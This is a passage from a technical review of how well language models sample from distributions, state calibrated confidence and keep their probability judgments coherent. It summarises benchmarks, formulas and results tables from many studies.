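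In one case study, the prompt gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of three conditions among hospital workers inside and outside surgical wards, and the share of staff in those wards. These figures imply that Sam, a hospital worker, has a probability of about 15% for burnout and 11% for anxiety. When asked for the probability of anxiety, the model gave the correct option, 11%, a token probability of 99.96%. But when completing a sentence about which condition Sam was most likely to have, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%. It then calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, and still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

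Completing the sentence was harder than answering the question with options. The rates for anxiety were 13% in surgical wards and 10% elsewhere, so the overall rate had to lie between them, and 11% was the only option that did. Completing the sentence required comparing three such overall rates before writing any of them down, so the contrast reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the form of the question. Even so, the completion was wrong whether the target was a frequency or a best guess.

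Mondal and colleagues found the same pattern in other scenarios across the ten models. The models usually answered the multiple-choice questions correctly but often favoured an unlikely outcome when completing the text, especially after reading about an earlier coin flip or a partly revealed die roll.

Token probabilities can be nearly right when the text describes a simple case. Llama-3.3-70B's token probabilities were almost uniform for a single roll of a die "equally likely to land on any of its faces". When the text also gave the result of an earlier roll, the model became more or less likely to repeat that result, although the rolls are independent. In a separate test with two equally likely options, A and B, the ten models gave A between 72% and 99%.

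### UnpredictaBench

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest of these tests of drawing. It has 448 problems, of which GPT-5.4 wrote 398 and a person wrote 50. Some name a distribution and ask for one sample from it. Others describe a real situation, such as an inspection that counts faulty parts, show a short Python program that uses random numbers, or ask for a random shuffle of a list.

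For each problem, they asked the model 100 separate times and compared its answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_model(x) − F_correct(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of draws at or below x. A model fails a problem if a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, and passes otherwise. KS@N is the percentage of problems it passes with N draws.

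This is a lenient standard. With 100 draws, a model fails only if the gap exceeds about 0.22. A model that always rolled a 4 would have a gap of 0.5, because it would never roll 3 or less, while a fair die does so half the time. It would fail with 100 draws but pass with 10, where the limit is about 0.7. A model that rolled a 4 in 30% of draws would usually pass even with 100 draws.

| Model, reasoning off | KS@10 | KS@100 |
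|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 88.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary random number generator | 100% | 100% |

Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, had the highest score of the models tested. General ability did not predict scores well, since GPT-5.4 scored below both the older GPT-4o and the very small Qwen3.5-2B. Switching on reasoning for four open-weight models raised KS@100 by 0 to 3.5 points on the text and code problems. Raising Nemotron's temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 had a larger effect, increasing its score on those problems from about 5% to about 40%.

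Many of the problems require the model to work out the distribution before drawing from it, so a low score can mean that the model got the distribution wrong or that it drew badly from the right one. Because the random number generator scored perfectly, one possible remedy for bad draws is to have the model write down the distribution and let software draw from it.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a method of this kind for getting more varied replies from a model. With the weighted draw that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out in code, it works as follows:

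1. The user asks for several replies and their probabilities. VentureBeat gives the wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution."
2. The model writes all the replies and probabilities in one response.
3. Software extracts them from the text.
4. A random number generator picks one reply, using the probabilities as weights.

For a die roll, the model would list six faces at 1/6 each, and a random number generator would pick one. For a joke about coffee, the model might list five candidates, but their weights would describe only those five jokes, which are a small part of what it could write.

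Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the lack of variety to the people who compare replies for training, because they tend to prefer familiar text. Training on their choices pushes a model towards its most typical reply. But the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different jokes, so even a model that always gives its most typical reply will still offer some variety there.

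The benefit of *Verbalized Sampling* may not come from the probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers on GPT-4o, and a version that added probabilities covered 87.2%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain request covered 92.4% and the version with probabilities covered 93.8%. However, coverage measures variety, not whether answers appear with the right frequencies.

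Jang and colleagues report the best result for frequencies. On their five simple distributions, GPT-4o's distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52 with every prompt that asked for one draw at a time, including those that asked for reasoning. The distance fell to 0.03 when they asked it to write out the distribution. This was an easier task, because the prompt had already specified the distribution and the model mainly had to restate it.

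The method also fails if the written probabilities are wrong. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. It could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, but when told to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave "heads" a token probability of 67.8%. The probabilities it wrote for individual outcomes had a median distance of 0.71 from the target, no better than its draws, so Verbalized Sampling helped little.

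They trained the model to draw correctly instead. The training compares each draw with the others in a group and gives it this reward:

reward = 2 × (target probability of the outcome − share of the other draws with that outcome)

If every other roll in the group is a 4, another 4 gets a reward of 2 × (1/6 − 1), or −1.67, while a 2 gets +0.33. The reward for one reply now depends on the rest, which solves the grading problem described above. After training, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%. On types of distribution not used in training, the median distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show fell from 0.589 to 0.376, while Verbalized Sampling reduced it only to 0.518. The trained model's draws were still far from accurate. Its scores on two general tests hardly changed.

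### Estimating survey answers

Opinion surveys are a more practical use for stated distributions. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, giving the model a description of a person and asking it to answer as that person would. Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement, and the model always gives the most likely answer for a member of that group. A hundred simulated members will then all agree, even if the model would have correctly answered 60% when asked directly what share of the group agrees.

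*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) compares three ways of getting a distribution of opinions from a model: reading the token probabilities of the answer options, having the model write a long sequence of simulated answers, and asking it to state the percentages. The stated percentages came closest to the human data. In a simpler test with a biased coin, the token probabilities were badly off, while stated odds and a written sequence of 30 flips did not show the same error. Meister and colleagues call the difference a "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

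Jang and colleagues measured this gap using GPT-4o and 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. With 100 simulated people per question, the average distance between the simulated and real answers was 0.46. In a smaller test that repeated each question 50 times for the same simulated person, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs. Asking once for the whole distribution, without simulated people, reduced the distance to 0.22. Matching the simulated people to Pew's respondents did not help, which suggests that the choice of people was not the problem.

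Stating the distribution also worked better than simulating people on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated distributions were least accurate, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49. Some uses, such as simulating a conversation, still need an answer from each simulated person. For these, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

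A distance of 0.22 still means that 22% of the responses are in the wrong category. Pham, Qu and colleagues, in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, report that the distributions a model writes directly are often miscalibrated, and that predictions get worse for unfamiliar cultures and subjects. The Pew results may also overstate the method's accuracy, because a model could have seen published survey figures in training. If nobody has surveyed a population, a user has no real answers to check the stated percentages against.

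## Stated confidence checked against answer keys

Quiz questions come with answer keys, so a researcher can check a model's confidence without knowing any exact odds. The researcher asks the model a question, gets an answer and a stated probability that it is correct, marks the answer against the key, and repeats this for hundreds of questions. The researcher can then compute the ECE, the Brier score and AUROC from the probabilities and marks alone.

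How overconfident a model appears depends partly on how its answers are marked. If the key has "Kennedy" and the model answers "President Kennedy", the answer is wrong under an exact-match rule but right under a rule that accepts any answer containing the key. When Kim and Kang switched from the lenient kind of rule to exact match, average accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7% across 15 combinations of model and question set. The models' stated confidence was unchanged, so they looked 10.6 points more overconfident.

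Measured overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that always states 90% is calibrated on a quiz where it gets 90% right and overconfident on a harder one. Figures from different question sets therefore don't reliably show whether one model is more overconfident than another.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five models trained on human feedback. It used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer meant the same as the one in the answer key.

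Many of these models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and took the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The result is a sampled frequency, although later work sometimes cites it as evidence about token probabilities. The table gives the ECE for the sampled frequency, then for a single stated number.

| Model | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
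|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

The stated number had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence often halved the error, but a single number did so only on the trivia questions. On the other two sets, the largest gains mostly came from asking for words instead of numbers. The model chose a phrase such as "likely", and the researchers replaced each commonly used phrase with the model's accuracy when using it on separate questions. Asking for several guesses in one response also helped. On TruthfulQA, single stated numbers were still very poorly calibrated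 for every model.

Better calibration did not always come with better separation of right from wrong answers. On the trivia and science questions, Claude 1's and Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated probabilities separated the two less well than sampled frequencies did. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for its answer first and its probability in a second message, ECE rose on all three sets, from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia and from 0.234 to 0.340 on science.

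Xiong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024). Most of the confidences they collected were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They also found that agreement among sampled answers predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

### A few round numbers

Newer models still favour a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge and school mathematics, and questions from TruthfulQA. Each model was asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without writing out its reasoning.

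| Model | Most common value | Share of answers with that value | Distinct values used | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 21 | 81% | 0.08 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 28 | 76% | 0.11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 24 | 72% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 19 | 79% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 17 | 78% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 15 | 68% | 0.17 |

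Each model's three most common confidence values accounted for between 78% and 92% of its answers. These values were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers it gave with 100% confidence, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those it gave with 95% confidence.

So few values make it hard to choose a threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues give an example from their test on 872 film-review sentences, where Qwen3-32B used only eight values. Suppose a program must be at least 98% accurate on the sentences it labels and may send the others to a person. If it sends the 205 least confident answers, its accuracy on the rest is 97.9%. The next available threshold sends 345, about 40% of the sentences, and gives 98.7%. No threshold lies between the two, so the program has to send another 140 sentences to meet the target.

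Their remedy, described earlier, weights each possible digit by its token probability. With it, the program reaches 98% accuracy by passing on about 28% of the sentences. Across four datasets, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, but ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method adds finer steps between the numbers the model gives most often, but the results are nearly as overconfident as before.

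The calculation is also approximate, because it treats the two digits as independent. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 89 or 90, so the average should be 89.5. The tens digit contributes 85, the average of 80 and 90. If the model happens to write 90, the units digit adds 0 and the result is 85. If it writes 89, the units digit adds 9 and the result is 94. Exact weights would need a separate run for each possible first digit.

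Sparse values can distort comparisons between methods too. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored each method by its average accuracy as a program rejects more and more of the least confident answers. If a method gives 100% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, the program can only keep all the answers or reject them all. By convention, accuracy counts as 100% once every answer is rejected. A straight line between these two points averages 85%, an accuracy that no threshold achieves, while a stepped line correctly gives 70%. Sampling four answers scored 0.808 with straight lines, the best of five methods, but 0.683 with steps, the worst of the five.

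With reasoning switched on, the five most common values still made up about 90% of the confidences that Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each stated as a single number.

### Changing the response scale

One possible remedy is a scale with fewer steps. Dai and Wang tried scales from 0–5 to 0–100 and recommend 0–20. They measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with a quantity from psychology called meta-d′:

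meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off, F is the share of wrong answers above it, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Dividing the result by a similar measure of performance on the task gives a ratio, where 1 means no information is lost. On the 0–20 scale, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also rose for the other five models compared.

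These gains are modest, and the cut-offs, which the researchers set at 90% and 95% of the range, may explain part of them. A model that often writes 95 on a 0–100 scale has to use another number on a 0–20 scale, and whether that number falls above or below the cut-off can change the result even if the model's knowledge is the same. Merdjanovska and colleagues found almost no difference in usefulness between a 0–9 and a 0–100 scale, with scores of 0.716 and 0.713 for Qwen3-32B.

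Models did worse on unusual scales. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratio for GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69, because models gave numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 18% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were well outside the range.

### The same answer in different contexts

Kim and Kang examined how much of the disagreement over stated and token confidence comes from how researchers measure them. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. The 20 model-dataset pairs each had 734 to 1,155 questions.

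Each model first wrote a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then kept the guess, its stated probability and its mark fixed, and measured the guess's token score after different texts. The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the guess's tokens, so an answer doesn't score lower just because it is long. The "bare" context contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The "original" context was the prompt that had produced the guess, including the request for a probability.

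For each context, they calculated the gap between the two readings:

gap = ECE of stated confidence − ECE of token confidence

A positive gap means the token reading is better calibrated. In the bare context, the gap's absolute value averaged 0.304. Moving to the original context changed the gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. The change was statistically distinguishable from zero in 19 of the 20 settings, and in eight it clearly reversed which reading was better.

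The reversals happen because the token score is usually too low in the bare context and too high in the original one. In a simplified example, the token scores are the study's averages, about 15% and 73%, and the model always states 90%. The table shows how far each of these figures is from the model's accuracy.

| Reading | Model right on 70% of questions | Model right on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|
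| Stated, 90% | 20 points | 60 points |
| Token, bare context, 15% | 55 points | 15 points |
| Token, original context, 73% | 3 points | 43 points |

On the easier quiz, the stated number does better than the token reading in the bare context but worse in the original one. On the harder quiz, the token reading does better in both contexts, but by much less in the original one. Because the gap moves in opposite directions on the two quizzes, averages can hide the effect. Over the 20 real settings, the average signed gap was +0.124 in the bare context and +0.126 in the original one.

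The ranking of the answers changed too. The AUROC gap moved by 0.189 on average, more than its average size of 0.145 in the bare context. In all 20 settings, the token score ranked the answers better in the original context.

The instruction to give only a short guess accounted for most of this movement, and the request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. The instruction probably matters because a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low token probability even when the model can answer correctly. Which reading is better can therefore differ between two prompts that never mention confidence, as it did in four settings under ECE and three under AUROC.

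The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models chose a letter from listed options, except in Qwen3.5-9B. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

A claim that stated confidence is better calibrated than token confidence, or the reverse, therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt used for each reading, the model, the questions and the marking rule. Switching the marking rule to exact match moved the ECE gap by 0.181 when the token score was read in the bare context, but by only 0.005 when it was read in the original context. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons, which used 15 methods in total, and found that four of the methods were reported without fully stating the context.

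They recommend that researchers publish the full prompt, the marking rule, how they combine token probabilities, and a ranking measure alongside ECE. They also advise against calling one reading better than another unless the statistical intervals support it.

They recommend that a program deciding whether to use a model's own answer read the token score in the prompt that produced that answer. A correction fitted in one context can't simply be reused in another. With one standard method, doing so raised the Brier score by 0.12 to 0.15 compared with a correction fitted in the right context.

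### Right answers and plausible wrong ones

Kim and Kang also tested what affects stated confidence by starting the model's reply with an answer they chose and letting the model write only the probability. This answer was either the one in the key or a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

The right answer got only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than the plausible wrong one. The two got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. Obviously unsuitable answers, taken from unrelated questions, got an average of 18%, compared with 76% for the plausible wrong answers.

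This hard test used only questions that at least one other model had got wrong, and the models' own accuracy was 24%. A model that doesn't know the answer can't be expected to recognise it reliably, but it should give both answers low probabilities rather than the high ones these models gave.

The wording of an answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. Models gave the main form 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. When the researchers supplied that alternative as the right answer, models gave slightly more confidence to plausible wrong answers than to right ones. Models usually write the main form themselves, so their stated confidence may partly reflect how familiar the wording is.

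### Confidence in a model's own answers

On questions they had answered wrongly, the models gave their own answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a larger effect by changing who appeared to have given the answer.

The researchers tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each of the four options appeared in turn as the answer, either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The researchers then asked the model for the percentage chance that the answer was correct. Stated confidence was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's reply, although the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3-30B. The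 difference for GPT-5.2 was 11 points.

A tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They recommend copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking how confident the model is in it. This needs no training and works with any chatbot.

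The multiple-choice results probably overstate how much asking for a distribution helps. Three of the four options are always wrong, so confidence should average 25% per option, and the models' averages were far higher. Almost anything that lowered their numbers would have improved calibration. The models were also rating answers they hadn't chosen, and the two prompts differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other).

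Tests on other tasks are more convincing. Stated confidence was 10 points higher for the model's own answers on school mathematics, 8 points higher on TruthfulQA, and 17 points higher on MMLU questions without listed options. ECE was also higher, by 0.06 to 0.15. But confidence differed little between right and wrong answers, so the method may lower the numbers without making them much more useful for identifying mistakes.

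### Frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 15 commercial models through the same 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that models could not train on them. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt told the models that 25% meant a random guess.

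The last column below is the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). An actual score below this figure means the model's confidence added useful information about individual answers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
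| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

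ECE fell by 44% between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and by 57% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in Brier scores. Opus 4.1 beat the constant forecast by 0.029 and Opus 4.6 by 0.079. Opus 4.6 had become underconfident on all four kinds of question, so its remaining error was no longer mainly overconfidence. Opus 4.6 scored about as well as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

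Newer models are not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, had the worst ECE of the 15, and its confidences were mostly near 25% or above 80%. The unknowable questions may also make the better models look better calibrated than they are, because a model can give a sensible number on them just by detecting that it is guessing.

A test from September 2026 shows a large difference between two newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models 102 chart-reading questions and 41 questions about financial documents, repeating the document questions three times. In the results below, the models had only the relevant documents to search.

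| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Charts | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Documents | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 89% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents | 92% | 89% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave almost the same confidence on both tasks, so it looked calibrated on the easy one and was about 16 points overconfident on the harder one. All 123 of its confidences on the document questions were 90% or higher. Fable 5 was underconfident on charts and close to calibrated on documents. When Sánchez added irrelevant files to the documents, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 89% of the time for Fable 5 and 81% of the time for GPT-5.6-sol.

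This was a small study by one company, and its automatic marking rejected some correct answers, for example when a model wrote "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting equivalent forms changed 46 of nearly 1,500 marks across six models, all from wrong to right. A broader provisional re-marking had a larger effect. Among wrong answers to questions with irrelevant files, it lowered the share with a stated confidence of 80% or more from 72% to about 50%.

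Neither study includes the models released since September 2026. Quiz results may also be a poor guide to how well stated confidence holds up on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 10% of them.

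## Whether a model's probabilities fit together

A coherence check compares a model's probabilities with each other, so it can find errors in forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance of a Democratic win in the 2028 election and a 55% chance of any other result. These add up to 105%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Passing the check is weak evidence of accuracy. Incoherent numbers can't all be right, but coherent ones can all be wrong.

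### Guaranteed losses

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases a general check on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The check treats each stated probability as the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A combination of bets at these prices that loses the model money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists. For example, someone could sell Gemini both election tickets for $1.05 and pay out exactly $1, so Gemini would lose five cents whatever the result.

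Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stake:

L = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake means selling the model a ticket. With a stake of half a dollar on each election ticket, the guaranteed profit is 0.5 × 0.05 dollars, or 2.5 cents. If L is zero, no other test of the same answers can reveal a violation of the rules of probability. Andrews stresses that coherent answers could still come from terrible beliefs.

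Making numbers coherent in the right way does improve them slightly. Suppose a model gives p for an event and q for its complement. The second answer implies a probability of 1 − q for the event, so average the two:

new p = (p + 1 − q) / 2

For the election this gives 47.5% and 52.5%. Whatever the true probability is, the mean squared error falls by (p + q − 1)²/4. Dividing by the total doesn't always reduce the error, and it made Gemma-2-9b's answers about dice slightly worse. But the guaranteed reduction is small: about 0.005 for a total that is 13.7 points off, which was Gemma's average on unfamiliar dice, where its squared error was 0.093.

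### The rules that researchers test

| Rule | Formula | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% for rain, 55% for no rain |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | 20% for rain, 25% for rain and wind |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) ≥ P(A) | 40% for rain, 35% for rain or wind |
| Total probability | P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z) | 30% for a delay if it rains, 10% if it doesn't, 35% overall |

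The rule of total probability applies when an event depends on something unknown, written z. One example in Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, concerns whether a fictional textile plant will close. A newspaper, the Gazette, reports that it won't, but the Gazette may be a careful or a careless source. Given the records in the prompt, the Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore

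0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307

The overall probability must lie between the two conditional ones. If a model gave 11.4% and 37.4% for these but 40% overall, its probabilities would be inconsistent, however likely it rated the Gazette to be careful.

### The first systematic study

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were kinds of weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rainy and cold, and half were political or social developments. For each pair, they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each one without the other. The models had to reply with only a number.

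They combined the answers into eight sums that equal zero if the answers are coherent. The sums differ in how many terms they add and subtract, which matters if a model's answers are all too high:

| Sum that should equal zero | Added terms minus subtracted terms | Result if every answer is 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | +5 points |
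| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | +10 points |

All four models showed roughly this pattern, as people do in similar experiments. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further above zero the sum was. In other words, the parts of an event tended to get more total probability than the event itself.

Answers pulled towards 50% would produce this pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths connect it to the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment that includes such a pull. In the extreme case, a model that always answered 50% would score 0, 50 and 100 points on the three sums in the table. Random errors that average zero would not produce the pattern, because they would tend to cancel out over the 24 pairs. The larger model in each family was closer to coherence, but none was fully coherent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 slightly increased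 the average incoherence.

Zhu and Griffiths also sent each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%, and the larger models' answers varied less. This variation makes individual violations hard to interpret. If each answer has a standard deviation of 5 points, the sum of the answers for an event and its complement has a standard deviation of about 7 points, even if the model's average answers add up to exactly 100%.

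### Simple rules and newer models

Later models violate the simple rules less often. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never violated the conjunction rule in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 violated it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had estimated state results shortly before the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions once for each person, using a prompt with that person's age, gender, education and state. It was told to respond as if the result were unknown.

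| Test | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100% of the two candidates' total in a state | 0.004 points | 24.8 points |
| Conjunctions rated above at least one part | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| Disjunctions rated below at least one part | 18.7% | 57.5% |

The near-perfect totals are weaker evidence of coherence than they appear, because GPT-5 had access to its last seven questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so it could get Trump's chance in Ohio by subtracting its earlier answer for Biden from 100%. Models that answered each question in a separate call could not do this.

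A model that passes one test may also fail another. GPT-5's probabilities for the four possible results in a pair of states added up to almost exactly 100%, yet nearly a fifth of its conjunctions broke the rule. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in Jev. Its answers for a label and its negation missed a total of 100% by about 6 points, but its answer for "X or Y" was about 14 points lower than the sum of its answers for X and Y.

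*From Prompts to Posteriors* compares asking related questions in separate chats with asking them in a single chat, using 30 sets of questions about future events. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B. When each question had its own chat, Dutch books were possible in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

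The errors in separate chats may have been small despite the high rates, because even a one-point gap permits a Dutch book. One of the rules also required the same answer to two wordings of a question, so ordinary variation between runs would break it.

### Separating conflicting judgments from noise

Potash's study, published in October 2026, measures the size of each gap and estimates how much of it is due to wording. It tests the rule of total probability, which matters for any system that builds an answer from smaller judgments. One example is Scientist AI, a model proposed by the organisation LawZero that would predict without pursuing goals.

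In each item, the model has to infer something that the prompt doesn't state. Some items give reports from sources that may be careful or careless, as in the textile example. Others give an inspection log for a machine with one of three possible faults. The hardest items involve a claim that is true only if all its parts are true, and they give reports on each part from sources of varying reliability. Most kinds of item come in two versions, one that gives every number needed and one that uses words such as "usually". Potash generated the items from known probabilities, so every question has an exact answer.

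If the unknown has K possible states, the model answers 1 + 2K questions, each in its own call. The textile example takes five calls: one for the overall chance of closure, two for whether the Gazette is careful or careless, and two for the chance of closure in each case. Potash combines the last four answers using the rule of total probability and compares the result with the direct answer:

gap = log odds of the direct answer − log odds of the combined answer

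The log odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A direct answer of 40% and a combined answer of 30.7% would give a gap of 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest that a model's answers are unstable but don't conflict on average. Gaps of +0.35, +0.3 and +0.25 would suggest a conflict that rewording doesn't remove. The persistent part is estimated as follows:

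persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − noise variance / 3

The last term corrects for the noise that remains after averaging three gaps. Without it, a coherent model with unstable answers would appear to have a persistent gap.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average gaps below come from 90 items, and the persistent gaps come from 83 cases with all three wordings. Brackets show 95% intervals.

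| Model | Average gap, points | Average gap, log odds | Persistent gap, log odds | Wording noise, log odds | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] | 0.51 | 7,200 |
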